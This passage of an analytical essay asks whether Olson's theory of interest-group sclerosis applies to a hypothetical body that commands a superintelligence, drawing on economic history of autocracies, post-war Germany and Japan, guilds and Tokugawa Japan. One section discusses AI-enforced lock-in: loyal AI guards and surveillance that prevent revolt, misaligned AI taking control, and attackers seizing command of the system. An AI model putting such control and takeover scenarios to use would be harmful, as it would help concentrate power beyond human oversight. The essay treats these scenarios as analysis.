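The pattern does not depend on any one country or definition of autocracy. Grier and Munger ran the estimate 134 times, leaving out a different country each time, and the initial penalty for autocracy stayed between 0.82 and 1.02 points. When they raised or lowered the threshold for autocracy, or compared each country's autocracy score with its democracy score, the peak stayed between 35 and 37 years.

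However, leaving out one country at a time cannot reveal a problem that affects a whole type of country. The sample includes the Soviet Union and several Persian Gulf oil monarchies. If such countries supply many of the oldest autocracies, a fall in oil prices or the failure of central planning could look like an effect of age. Adjusting for calendar year removes shocks that hit every country equally, but not shocks that hit mainly oil exporters.

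Researchers often guard against lasting differences between countries by giving each country its own baseline, known as a country fixed effect, so that the estimate compares a country only with itself at other times. Grier and Munger left these out because many countries kept the same type of regime for the whole period. With fixed effects, those countries would have contributed nothing to the estimated harm from autocracy. Fixed effects would also have made the effect of age harder to estimate. Where a regime never changes, its age rises by one each calendar year, so the straight-line part of the age effect can't be separated from the passage of time. Their choice was reasonable, but lasting differences between countries may account for some of the curve.

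They also included very few controls, to keep countries with poor data in the sample, and did not adjust for starting income. Many old democracies are rich and have little catching up left to do, so this omission probably makes them look worse than they should, which strengthens the finding that they do not decay. It is a bigger problem for the results on autocracies, because an autocracy that grows quickly for 35 years by copying richer countries will slow down as it runs out of things to copy, even if its officials never collude. Murrell and Olson had adjusted for catch-up in their study of planned economies and still found a relative decline, but planned economies are only one kind of autocracy.

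Reverse causation could produce the early rise. Grier and Munger considered whether growth leads to democracy and judged the effect too small to worry about. But growth may also affect which autocracies survive. In a hypothetical group of 100 new autocracies, half always grow at 4% a year and half never grow. If half of the remaining stagnant ones fall each decade and none of the others do, average growth among the survivors rises from 2% at the start to 2.7% after ten years, 3.2% after twenty and 3.6% after thirty, even though no country's own growth rate has changed.

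The same selection cannot easily explain the later decline, because it should leave the oldest autocracies looking best. Grier and Munger also dropped about 210 country-years in which a regime was in transition. Some old autocracies presumably ended in economic crisis, so omitting those years may understate the decline. The fall after 36 years is therefore more convincing evidence than the earlier rise that age itself has an effect, although the lack of controls for oil and catch-up remains a serious weakness.

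A commanding body whose members choose their own successors would count as an autocracy under this definition. If the curve applied to it, growth would begin to slow within the founders' working lives. Whether it applies depends on why old autocracies slow down. If the reason is an ageing ruler with no settled successor, a body that replaces its members by a fixed procedure might avoid the problem. If the reason is instead that insiders gradually learn to protect one another, orderly replacement could make the slowdown worse, because their alliances would continue after the original members left.

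The data do not separate these explanations, because kings, generals and party committees are all in one category. Comparing committee-run autocracies with one-person dictatorships of the same age would give better evidence.

Even if the average pattern is real, it is a weak guide to any particular regime. Adding all the age terms and the separate curve for autocracies raises the share of variation in yearly growth explained from 9.7% to only 10.2%. A low figure is normal because yearly growth is noisy, but with such a slight tendency across thousands of country-years, one body could still do much better or much worse than the average.

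### How far the results reach

Grier and Munger's growth figures cover 54 years, and the curves they draw for the two kinds of regime stop at a regime age of 70. A commanding body would last for centuries. At a regime age of 300, their equation for autocracies predicts that the economy will shrink by more than 60% a year. Equations with squared terms produce absurd results like this when extended far beyond the data. A decline that levelled off at 80 years would look much the same in this sample as one that continued for centuries.

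Harish and Paik (2019), in *Historical state stability and economic development in Europe*, studied how long periods of state rule lasted in European regions over the past two thousand years. Regions where state rule was typically either brief or very long are poorer today than regions in between. Harish and Paik think that too much stability probably allowed elites to capture the state and stifle innovation, but this is their interpretation, and many other things that happened over two millennia could also have affected how wealthy these regions are.

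*State history and economic development* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2017) covers 159 present-day countries from 3500 BCE onward. For each fifty-year period, it records whether a state existed, whether its rulers were local and how much of the territory it controlled. Countries with roughly 2,000 years of accumulated state experience tend to have the highest incomes today. Younger states such as Britain, Denmark and Japan have overtaken much older ones such as Iraq, Turkey and China.

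This record does not test the effect of one unbroken regime. Iraq has had states for thousands of years, but conquest and revolt replaced them many times, and under Olson's theory each replacement should have cleared away some of the old coalitions. Borcan and colleagues' explanation also depends on there being more than one state, because it proposes that old states become too centralised and stagnate, while younger states learn from the older states' experience and mistakes and surpass them.

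Other societies also limit the damage seen in all these samples. A country whose lobbies discourage invention can still import vaccines and computers from places where invention continues. Its income may stay below that of other countries, but it keeps rising as they advance. A commanding body with no independent societies around it would have nobody to copy. Existing data could therefore understate the damage from sclerosis in such a body, unless the superintelligence kept making discoveries and the members let people use them.

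The samples also come from economies that run on human work, where the interest groups are mostly unions, trade associations and professions. In an automated economy, output could keep growing while the body was deadlocked, so income growth would no longer be a sign of whether the body had become sclerotic. A better measure would be how long the body took to withdraw an order after most members came to think it was a mistake. No dataset records this for anything resembling a commanding body.

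Even a small effect would matter over centuries. If sclerosis lowered growth by half a percentage point a year, which is the gap that remains in Zhorayev and He's data, most of the tests could easily miss it. Yet if it lasted 300 years, the economy would end up less than a quarter as large as it would otherwise have been. A few decades of data without a clear effect are therefore weak reassurance for a body that plans to last for centuries. They are equally weak evidence of decline, because nobody has observed whether a half-point effect would persist, fade or grow over that time.

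## Defeat, revolution and disaster as remedies

Olson expected that a lost war or a revolution would sooner or later break up the interest groups that make an ordinary country sclerotic, which limits how long such groups can accumulate. A body that commands superintelligence has no enemy to impose that limit. Some other disaster would have to do it, and most disasters would leave the groups intact.

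### What a shock has to destroy

An upheaval can help growth in the way Olson described only if it breaks up interest groups or ends their influence over policy. If an earthquake flattens a country's steelworks, for example, the steelmakers lose a lot of money, but their association keeps its members, officers and tariff, and now has a strong case for a subsidy.

Fast growth also requires a stable government afterward. Econlib quotes Olson's prediction that when a dictatorship or an occupying army has destroyed a country's coalitions, the country should grow fast "after a free and stable legal order is established".

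The end of communism was an enormous shock, but many interest groups survived it. In his last book, *Power and Prosperity*, Olson asked why economies did so much better after the defeat of fascism than after the fall of communism. His answer was roughly that the large state enterprises outlived the regime and kept lobbying. Their managers still knew one another and still ran the factories.

### Germany and Japan against Britain

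Olson's main examples were West Germany and Japan. Dictatorship had crushed or absorbed many independent organisations there before 1945, and the Allied occupiers then acted against cartels and, in Japan, the family-owned holding companies (*zaibatsu*). According to the blogger Greenspun's summary of the 1982 book, Olson added that the new trade unions in both countries tended to be broad, which gave them a reason to care about the whole economy. Britain, by contrast, had "the longest immunity from dictatorship, invasion, and revolution" of any major nation, and a dense network of old unions and associations.

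The growth figures fit this account well. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that between 1950 and 1973 output grew by a little over 9% a year in Japan, about 6% in West Germany and about 3% in Britain. Over those 23 years Japan's economy grew nearly eightfold, while Britain's nearly doubled. West Germany's growth was fastest in the 1950s, at nearly 8% a year. *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) describes this as the fastest growth in Europe.

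Tang (1994), in *Distributional Coalitions, the State, and Economic Development*, extended the argument to Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where income per person grew by more than 6% a year for 25 years. Tang argued that the Second World War had destroyed coalitions there and so left governments free to intervene successfully. Regressions on twenty developing countries generally linked fast growth to weak coalitions and strong states. But the Philippines also went through Japanese occupation and very destructive fighting, and Tang's table shows income per person there growing by 1.3% a year, the same as the average for the twelve Latin American countries in the sample.

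Germany also lost two world wars, but only the second defeat led to an economic miracle, even though the first came with a revolution. Eichengreen (2025) reports in *The German Economic Miracle, Then and Now* that two new books on this contrast reject the conventional accounts of the recovery. Olson could reply that only the first defeat left the interest groups in place, but that reply depends on what happened to the groups after 1945.

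### Rebound, catch-up and the groups that survived

An economy that has suddenly stopped working can grow very fast just by starting up again. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate that output in what became West Germany fell by about two thirds between mid-1944 and mid-1945. Most of the factories survived, and industrial capacity in 1948 was 13% higher than in 1936. But Allied bombers had concentrated on railways, power stations and synthetic fuel, so coal could not reach the factories. In 1947, West German mines still produced only 52% as much coal as in 1938.

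As a result, total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 69% in West Germany between 1944 and 1946, compared with 12% in Britain. West German productivity then rose by 15% to 20% a year until 1950, and Eichengreen and Ritschl think there was still considerable room for recovery after that.

A rough calculation shows how much growth a rebound could supply even if no lobbies had disappeared. West German output in 1948 was 64% of its 1938 level. Suppose that without the war it would have grown by 2% a year. Getting back to that path by 1960 would then have required growth of about 7.6% a year for twelve years.

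Germany also had room for ordinary catch-up. Its output per hour had never reached 75% of the British level before 1950, and many Germans still worked on small farms and could move into industry. Eichengreen and Ritschl think this catch-up mattered much less than the rebound. Britain had less to gain from either, because it had not fallen as far or started as far behind.

None of this rules out Olson's explanation, since a country can rebound and lose its lobbies at the same time. But many of the organisations came back. German interest groups had pressed their claims in the 1920s through collective bargaining and workers' representation in company decisions, and both returned quickly. Laws passed from the early 1950s drew heavily on legislation from the Nazi period. Eichengreen and Ritschl conclude, contrary to Olson, that continuity helped the recovery.

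Other historians of the period agree that Olson exaggerated the break after 1945. Paqué, in *The Causes of Post-War Slumps and Miracles*, compared the German economy in the 1920s and 1950s and found the break much less complete than Olson assumed. Tolliday's history of Volkswagen describes quarrelling interest groups and rival political coalitions around the company in the 1950s. Tolliday thinks they could well have stopped its growth in less favourable circumstances.

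Japan's record is similar. The occupiers broke up the *zaibatsu*, but many of their former companies regrouped around banks during the 1950s. Local farm cooperatives took over much of the staff and property of the wartime agricultural associations and became one of the country's strongest lobbies. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson traced the officials who guided industry after the war to the ministries that had controlled it before and during the war. Landlords fit Olson's argument better, because land reform transferred most of their rented land to the tenants and they never recovered their influence.

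Olson's best defence is probably that the groups came back in a different form. German unions were divided by craft, politics and religion before 1933, but after the war most of their members belonged to sixteen large unions under one federation. If the breadth of the groups is what matters, counting the organisations that survived is the wrong test. But this defence changes the remedy, because it credits the way people rebuilt the groups much more than their destruction.

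Britain soon stopped fitting the comparison. Rosser, in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, points out that Margaret Thatcher's governments broke the power of many British interest groups just as Olson's book came out. Britain had suffered no invasion or revolution, so defeat cannot be the only way to clear out coalitions. But Thatcher needed voters who could remove the previous government, and a commanding body might not have such voters.

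### Reform under French occupation

One country's recovery after a war can't show how much was due to the loss of its interest groups and how much to the war's other effects. A better test would compare many neighbouring places, some of which lost their old elites for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) found conditions close to such a test in Germany after the French Revolution.

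French armies occupied parts of western and northern Germany at various times between 1792 and 1815. They abolished the guilds, which controlled who could enter a trade, ended the nobility's feudal rights over peasants, and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. France wanted defensible borders and allies who shared its principles, and it had little reason to pick places likely to industrialize.

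Acemoglu and colleagues followed 19 German territories from 1700 to 1900 and measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. Their main comparison covers the 13 territories west of the Elbe. In 1800 about 12% of people in the occupied territories lived in such towns, compared with 8% in the others. By 1900 the figures were 44% and 36%.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' main estimate, each year of French rule was associated with an urban share of the population 0.63 percentage points higher by 1900, though the estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.41). The longest occupation, 19 years, would correspond to about 12 points. The benefit appeared only after 1850, which they attribute to the arrival of modern industry, when barriers to new businesses began to matter more. The estimates for the three dates after the occupation are jointly close to significant at the 5%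 level (p = 0.053), but not when all territories are weighted equally (p = 0.46).

The study also shows what happened when the old rulers returned. Its reform index averages the number of years that the civil code, the end of serfdom, the land reforms and the end of the guilds had been in force. The table uses Acemoglu and colleagues' dates, some of which later critics dispute.

| Territory | Years of French rule | Ruler after 1815 | End of the guilds | Reform index in 1850 |
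|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | 1795 | 50 |
| Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | 1809 | 28 |
| Brunswick | 6 | Old dynasty | 1808–15, then 1864 | 16 |
| Hesse-Kassel | 6 | Old dynasty | 1808–16, then 1869 | 15 |
| Hanover | 3 | Old dynasty | 1808–15, then 1869 | 14 |
| Baden | 0 | Unchanged | 1862 | 34 |

The Rhineland kept its reforms because new local elites who had gained from them fought to preserve them, and because Prussia was already inclined towards reform. Brunswick had as many years of French rule as Westphalia, but its dynasty came back and restored the guilds for half a century. By 1850 all three restored states had less experience of reform than Baden, which the French had never occupied. Removing the privileged groups for six years may achieve very little if the occupiers then leave.

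It is much less certain whether the reforms raised growth. *The French revolution and German industrialization* (Kopsidis and Bromley, 2015) challenges the study's account of German development, arguing that the regions that industrialised early had industry before the French arrived and were well supplied with coal. It also corrects the dates of several reforms. Acemoglu and colleagues had partly anticipated the point about coal, and found that their estimate hardly changed when they left out the Ruhr coalfield.

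The statistics have a more serious weakness, because with only 13 or 19 territories, standard methods can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged the problem but kept the standard figures as their main results. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, used a method designed for small numbers of groups and obtained a far wider range. The effect of the Rhineland's 19 years of French rule on urban population in 1900 could be anything from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 41. Edwards calls the data uninformative, which seems right.

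Edwards then used more detailed data on 447 Prussian counties, measuring prosperity by teachers' pay, tax revenue, labourers' wages and other figures. Most of the occupied counties lay in the west, which had been richer before the French came. After adjusting for these regional differences, Edwards found no visible benefit from French rule, even where it had lasted 19 years. This evidence is stronger than the original study's, but France had ruled 67 of the 68 Rhineland counties, so a comparison within regions probably reveals little about the place where reform went deepest.

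The best-designed test of Olson's remedy therefore neither confirms nor refutes it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that where the French reforms worked, they did so because they attacked many privileges at once and weakened the local elites who might have reversed them. They see the same breadth in the post-1945 reforms in Germany and Japan, but say they have no evidence that breadth was the reason for success.

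### Crises that end a deadlock

A crisis might also help without destroying any group. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen considered a government whose deficits cannot continue. Everyone wants them to end, but two groups disagree about who should pay, and the group that gives in first will pay more. Each knows how much the delay hurts its own members but can only guess how much it hurts the other group's. So each group holds out, hoping the other is suffering more.

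A group will wait another year if its chance of winning that year, multiplied by the gain from winning, exceeds what it would lose from the delay. Suppose winning is worth 100 more to a group than losing, and its opponent has a 5% chance of giving in each year. The expected gain from waiting a year is then 5, so the group holds out if it would lose 4 from the delay and gives in if it would lose 10.

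Drazen and Vittorio Grilli took the idea further in *The Benefit of Crises for Economic Reforms* (1993), arguing that everyone may end up better off if worse conditions bring an earlier settlement. In an invented example, each side in a dispute loses 120 in total if it loses 4 a year for thirty years, but only 30 if it loses 10 a year and the dispute ends after three years.

The evidence that crises lead to reform is mixed. Drazen and William Easterly, in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001), found that countries with extremely high inflation later did better than countries where it had been only moderately high. The same was true of extreme gaps between official and black-market exchange rates. They found no such pattern for budget deficits, trade imbalances or falling output. In 2006 Alesina, Silvia Ardagna and Francesco Trebbi found that governments were more likely to bring deficits and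 inflation under control in a crisis, especially if they were strong or newly elected.

The economist Dani Rodrik objected in 1996 that reform after a crisis is about as surprising as smoke after a fire, since people rarely change policies that seem to work. The idea that crises cause reform is also hard to refute, because if a terrible year brings no reform, a believer can always say that it was not terrible enough. Hyperinflation does seem to prompt reform, but a long slump often does not.

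The members of a commanding body, however, could live comfortably through a deadlock, so a bloc in the example above might lose only 0.1 from a year of it. The bloc would then keep waiting as long as its opponent had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of giving in. The suffering of people outside the body would shorten the dispute only if some members cared enough about them.

### How many groups a long calm would leave

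A toy model, invented here rather than taken from Olson, shows what the body would lose by being safe from shocks. Suppose that one lasting coalition forms every ten years, and that shocks which clear away every coalition arrive at random, once every fifty years on average. At a typical moment, the average time since the last shock is fifty years, so the society has five coalitions on average. A society that goes 300 years without a shock has thirty.

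Under these assumptions, the chance of no shock in a given 300 years is about a quarter of one per cent, which is one reason there is so little historical evidence about how a body that nothing can disturb would behave.

The German evidence suggests that real shocks remove only some of the groups. The long-run average rises from five to ten if each shock removes half of them, and to twenty-five if each removes only a fifth. A country with frequent but superficial upheavals may therefore end up with almost as many interest groups as one that has had three centuries of peace, and also suffer the damage the upheavals cause.

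A small body might run out of possible coalitions. Suppose that its members share only twenty interests strong enough to hold a coalition together, and that each unorganised interest has a 0.5% chance of organising in any year. At first, coalitions form at the same pace as before, but the pace slows as fewer interests remain. After 300 calm years, the expected number is between fifteen and sixteen, instead of the thirty expected at a constant pace, and it can never exceed twenty. If Woodruff is right that Soviet ministries had learned to block the planners within a decade or so, a small body might approach its limit much sooner. Its sclerosis would then begin almost at once but eventually stop getting worse.

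The model treats every coalition as equally harmful, although one bloc of seven can do more damage than a dozen pairs. It also assumes that shocks are independent of coalitions. In real countries, sclerosis may lead to revolution or invasion, so the most sclerotic countries may lose their coalitions sooner. A commanding body would also lack this correction.

### The shocks that could still arrive

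*AGI and Lock-in* examines whether the usual ways in which states have lost their stability would still apply to a dominant institution. It focuses on threats to the institution's survival, so it does not cover which of them might clear away interest groups inside. A threat could shake up the institution's members without toppling it.

Invasion is the remedy in most of Olson's best cases. Foreign armies ended Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. By assumption, nobody could do this to a commanding body. An earthquake or computer failure could not substitute for invasion, even if it did as much damage, because an occupier also brings its own officials and owes nothing to the local guilds.

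*AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes rebellion by coup, in which a government's own soldiers turn on it or stand aside, from an uprising that succeeds even though the soldiers stay loyal. Replacing human soldiers and police with loyal AI systems would remove the danger of a coup. An uprising would fail because the institution could watch everyone. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about ten dollars an hour. If that price kept falling, even a separate AI guard for each person would take only a small part of a rich economy's resources.

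The paper adds that people who cannot revolt might still be able to vote. If outsiders elected the members, elections could partly substitute for a revolution, but only as long as the members chose to keep holding them.

*Death.* According to the paper, the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests a smaller effect. Medicine might eventually end ageing, and the members of a commanding body would then lose office only through accidents, resignations or rules.

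If members do die, their deaths may dissolve some bargains and leave others untouched. Suppose seven members have an unwritten pact, and each successor has a 90% chance of honouring it. The chance that all seven successors honour it is about 48%. Once each seat has changed hands three times, the chance that every successor has done so falls to about 11%, so death would be a good remedy for a pact that depends on personal loyalty.

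It would do much less against a pact that the members had turned into a standing order to the superintelligence. The order would stay in force after all seven had died, until somebody collected enough votes to repeal it. Members who expected to die would have the strongest reason to turn their bargains into standing orders.

*Natural disaster.* *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural events have about one chance in 10,000 per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Over 300 years, that is about three in 10,000. An institution run by AI should be safer still, because the diseases that cause pandemics do not infect computers. Asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years. Nuclear power or large stores of energy could keep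 the machines running until sunlight returned.

Smaller disasters would be more common but mostly useless as remedies. A volcano that buried the coastline in the earlier example would end the dispute about building there, but it would not break up the coalition that had traded votes over it. An accident that killed most of the members at one meeting would come much closer to the shock Olson had in mind, but it would not guarantee a better body. If the dead members had named successors, the successors might inherit their alliances along with their seats.

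Alien contact is the main exception in the paper's argument, because an alien civilisation could be stronger than anything on Earth. But models of how civilisations might spread suggest that people will probably wait billions of years to see one, so contact is of no practical use to a body that might become sclerotic within a century.

### War among the commanders and failure of the machine

With outside enemies gone, the members could still turn on one another. If the superintelligence always obeys the body's decision rule, a minority has no army, so an ordinary civil war could not begin. A dispute over the rule itself is more plausible. Suppose one of the twelve members dies, leaving six on one side and five on the other, and each side recognises a different heir to the empty seat. The superintelligence would have to accept one of them. Accepting the smaller side's heir would split the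 body six against six, while accepting the larger side's heir would give that side seven votes and leave the other five members powerless.

A victory of seven members over five would break up some coalitions and strengthen another. Twelve members form 66 pairs. If every pair had one private bargain, expelling the five losers would end the ten bargains among them but leave the 21 among the winners, nearly a third of the total. The remaining 35 would be between a winner and a loser, and the winners could keep whatever suited them. The winners would also have become used to acting as a bloc.

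The superintelligence might fail instead. If it stopped obeying altogether, the body would no longer command anything, and its interest groups would hardly matter. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that a world that failed to align its AI would end up controlled by misaligned systems.

A temporary breakdown could do more good. If the machine stopped for a month, members who had ignored a dispute for fifty years would suddenly need one another's help to keep the power on. Delay would then harm them, as it does in Drazen and Grilli's model, and they might settle old arguments. They might equally agree on a repair, restart the machine and return to their old positions, with their coalitions intact after a month of discomfort.

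The paper's main uncertainty about outside threats is computer security. Concentrating power in one system might allow a worldwide attack that would do little harm in a more divided world. Under Olson's theory, an attacker who could change whose orders the superintelligence obeyed would be an invader, even without an army. The old coalitions might well disappear, but the attacker would then hold their power, and nothing in the theory suggests that the attacker would use it well or give it back.

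An attack that only destroyed data would be less dangerous and less helpful. Members would remember most of what others had promised them, and a bloc that still had seven votes could pass its orders again the next morning.

### Whether backups would keep the bargains too

Even this limited disruption would occur only if the records stayed lost. The scattered copies that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends would let an institution recover its information and AI systems after any local disaster. They are a sensible precaution against fire, earthquake and sabotage, but they would protect a bad rule as reliably as a good one.

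The body could in principle archive its founding purpose and leave out later deals. If a disaster then wiped the working systems, everyone would return to the original terms, a fairly thorough version of Olson's remedy. But the members would decide what went into the archive. A member with a veto over building on the coast would want that veto copied as carefully as the founding document. Most colleagues would have some privilege of their own to add, so few would vote to leave the later deals out.

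The paper even gives a respectable reason for including such deals. People with different values could design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, which would let them trust agreements they otherwise couldn't. The founders might need this kind of guarantee before they agreed to share power. But the same method would let any seven of their successors guarantee a much worse bargain, and no one could tell from the copies which bargain was which.

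In Hanover, the guilds could return only after the old dynasty had regained power and undone the French reforms. If a commanding body restored itself from a complete archive, every veto would take effect again as soon as the machine restarted.

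## Competition from outside, and competition built inside

Olson also described a peaceful remedy, competition from outside. Suppose the weavers' guild in a town runs a cartel. Once trade is free, shoppers can buy cloth from the next town, a merchant can move the looms to a village outside the guild's territory, and young people the guild turned away can learn weaving somewhere else. The guild keeps its charter and officers, but its members can no longer charge much more than weavers elsewhere.

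Merging several territories into one market or government, which Olson called jurisdictional integration, makes things harder still for the weavers. A guild that once needed a friendly town council now has to persuade a national parliament in which its town has a handful of seats, or ally with weavers from fifty other towns. Large groups organise slowly, so the merged territory should grow faster for some decades before new coalitions form at the larger scale.

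### Olson's three cases

Olson's 1982 book applied this argument to Germany, the United States and Japan. In 1834 most German states formed the Zollverein, a customs union under Prussian leadership that removed tariffs between its members. The American Constitution barred the states from taxing one another's goods, so craftsmen in one state could not keep out furniture from the next. Japan opened to foreign trade in the 1850s, and Western treaties then held most of its tariffs to about 5% for decades. All three countries industrialised quickly afterwards, though they also acquired railways and foreign machinery during the same period.

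The German case is less peaceful than it looks, because rival states created the conditions for the customs union just after a long war. *How Britain Unified Germany* (Wolf and Huning) traces the union to the Congress of Vienna, where the powers that had beaten Napoleon redrew the map in 1815. Britain intervened in a dispute over Poland and Saxony, and Prussia ended up with the Rhineland and Westphalia, which did not fit its strategy. The new borders changed what German rulers could earn by taxing imports and goods in transit, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

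The union also did not abolish guilds, which survived in Baden and Hesse-Kassel into the 1860s. Cheap cloth from outside may have made the weavers' guilds harmless long before then, but it would have done little to weaken the bakers' guilds, because few people buy their bread in another state.

### Why the next town matters

In *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, Desmet and Parente (2013) model craftsmen who try to block a machine that makes their skills unnecessary. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the machine costs 25 to install and saves 1 on each unit sold. The craftsmen can strike, riot or go to court, imposing costs of up to 30 on anyone who installs it.

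A workshop that sells 20 units has no use for the machine, so the craftsmen have no reason to organise against it. A workshop that sells 40 would gain 15, which is too little to overcome resistance, so a guild forms and blocks the machine. At 60 units the gain is 35, which is enough for the owner to fight the guild or buy it off. Guilds should therefore be common in medium-sized markets and rare in small and large ones. Desmet and Parente find this pattern in records of Italian guilds from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century.

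They also cite cases from other historians. In the west of England, woollen workers fiercely resisted two new machines, the gig mill and the scribbling machine, and the region lost its lead to the West Riding of Yorkshire, which had no organised guilds to block the machines. Leiden, which banned guilds, introduced 180 new types of worsted cloth between 1580 and 1797. In the Flemish town of Oudenaarde in 1541, masters in local trades such as baking and shoemaking employed one or two apprentices, while those who made tapestries for export employed about thirty people each. Their VoxEU column adds that American iron-ore unions gave up restrictive work practices in the 1980s, when Brazilian exporters began to compete, and that productivity then rose.

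Laws ended the guilds in the Netherlands in 1784, in France in 1791 and in England in 1835, which is an obvious objection to Desmet and Parente's theory. They reply that such laws may reflect the growing power of industry. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since the abolition of guilds by law then counts in its favour too. Historians also disagree about what guilds did. Desmet and Parente cite S. R. Epstein, who thought that guilds helped pass on skills, though he too accepted that they sometimes fought new machines. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) argues that institutions such as guilds arise and survive because of political conflict over who gets what, which is much closer to Olson's view.

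Market size alone can't explain why England industrialised nearly two centuries before China, since China had enormous markets. *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2017; journal version 2020) therefore emphasises competition between the places that guilds control more than market size. In the example above, suppose two neighbouring towns each buy 40 units and each has its own guild. A workshop that installs the machine can undercut the other town and sell 80, for a gain of 55. Its own guild can impose costs of only 30, so the workshop still comes out ahead. If one guild covers both towns and can impose costs of 60, the workshop loses by installing the machine, even though the market is just as large.

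Desmet and colleagues support the theory with historical evidence on guilds and innovation, and by fitting a version of the model to conditions in England and China. The fitted model puts the start of industry at about the right time in both countries. This result is encouraging, but it is not a very demanding test, because there are only two dates to match and the countries also differed in coal, wages, science and overseas trade.

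Mokyr and Nye, both economic historians, give Parliament much more of the credit in Britain. They argue that it became able to weaken privileges when needed, once those who gained from industry could compensate or overcome those who lost. A strong central body might therefore be able to remove local monopolies without outside competition, although Britain was competing with France at the time, and Parliament broke up other people's privileges more often than its members' own.

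If Desmet and colleagues are right, a commanding body would be in an awkward position, because it would govern the largest market there has ever been and any coalition among its members would cover all of it. Olson's remedy of merging territories would also no longer be available, since once only one territory is left, there are no foreign producers to undercut anyone.

### Japan under the Tokugawa

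Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, from 1603 to 1868, is probably the nearest historical example of a polity without rivals. From the 1630s the shoguns allowed only a little foreign trade, and for two centuries no foreign power seriously threatened them. The resemblance is incomplete, because Japan contained about 260 domains whose lords kept their own soldiers, taxes and laws.

Before unification, competition between lords had worked much as Olson would expect. *Brotherhoods and Stock Societies* (Nagata, 2008) describes medieval trade associations that paid a temple or nobleman for protection and tried to monopolise markets. There were a few dozen by 1200 and several thousand by the sixteenth century. Rival warlords then abolished them to draw trade to their own castle towns and to deprive the associations' patrons of income.

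Once the rivalry ended, associations slowly returned. The shogunate banned unregulated ones in 1657, but ten wholesalers in Edo, now Tokyo, formed one anyway around the end of the century. The government came to accept such groups, and in 1721 it required merchants and craftsmen in various trades to join one. By the nineteenth century the wholesalers' association had 65 groups and 1,995 shares, each serving as a licence to trade.

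The rulers created many of these associations themselves, so the pattern resembles Olson's accumulation but differs in origin, since his lobbies capture a government from outside. The rulers used pawnbrokers' associations to control interest rates, associations of second-hand clothes dealers to watch for stolen goods, and brewers' associations to limit how much rice went into sake. The shogunate licensed monopolies because they saved it the work of policing trade and, by the late eighteenth century, also because they paid taxes.

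Some of the monopolies were weak. In 1755 the soy sauce brewers of Kyoto formed an association with 176 members, which soon won the right to keep out outside brewers but never managed to enforce it. Brewers from Bizen province refused to join and sold directly to shops, and the lords of exporting domains pressed for their merchants to have access. By the early nineteenth century outsiders dominated the Kyoto market with better and cheaper sauce. Competition from other domains thus replaced some of the foreign competition that Japan had lost.

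Japan's shogunate abolished the merchant associations in 1841 because it believed they kept prices high, and restored them in 1851. *The Role of the Merchant Coalition in Premodern Japanese Economic Development* (Okazaki, 2001) treats the ban as a natural experiment. Okazaki hypothesizes that the associations enforced contracts that the courts would not. Between 1661 and 1843, the shogunate announced ten times that its courts would refuse to hear certain lawsuits over credit. Merchants relied instead on boycotts, so anyone who cheated one member of an association lost the business of every member.

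If that was their main effect, trade should have suffered under the ban, and it did. The real money supply, which Okazaki uses as a measure of economic activity, had grown by about 0.6% a year in the nine years before the ban, despite two years of severe famine. It shrank by about 2.3% a year during the ban. Rice prices in different parts of the country also moved together less closely. Their average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.49, with declines in 70 of the 78 pairs of markets.

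The evidence is good but has two weaknesses. The ban was part of a wider set of reforms that also restricted luxury dress, and that restriction alone could explain why sales at a large Edo kimono shop fell in 1842. Suddenly abolishing associations may also harm a market more than never having had them. Even so, banning organised groups across the board did not solve the problem as the shogunate had expected.

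Okazaki also points out that the boycotts worked because of the monopoly, since a cheat who could easily trade with outsiders had little to fear. In Japan, the useful boycotts therefore depended on the harmful monopoly. A superintelligence that enforced every contract would make the boycotts unnecessary, so members of a commanding body who still wanted to license a monopoly would lose their best excuse for it.

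Historians have long disagreed about how far the economy stagnated. *From the Tokugawa Period to the Meiji Restoration*, an older article in the *Kyoto University Economic Review*, describes a feudal system in which farmers fed an unproductive warrior class. *The New Economic Policy in the Closing Days of the Tokugawa Shogunate* (1929), in the same journal, reports considerable growth in commerce and industry from the middle of the period. Okazaki cites estimates that the money supply did not grow from 1725 to 1790, then grew about 0.7% a year until 1856. These estimates reflect output only if people held money in a constant proportion to their incomes. Other researchers date the start of lasting growth to about 1820.

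Japan was not catching up with the leading economies. Maddison roughly estimates that its income per person rose by a little under 30% between 1600 and 1820, compared with about 75% in Britain. Aphornsuvan's *Merchant Capital in Tokugawa Japan* argues that merchants grew rich by trading goods without taking control of production, and that they were much less important politically than economically. On that view, the obstacle was the whole social order, of which the associations were only a small part.

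In 1853 Matthew Perry arrived with an American naval squadron and demanded that Japan open its ports. Regular trade began in 1859. The economists Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated in 2005 that the direct gain from trade was at most 8% or 9% of national income, far too little to explain Japan's later growth. The political effects were greater. The opening made the shogunate look weak, and two strong domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the coalition that overthrew it in 1868. Within a few years the new Meiji government had abolished the domains and the old trade associations, and it soon ended the warriors' hereditary stipends as well.

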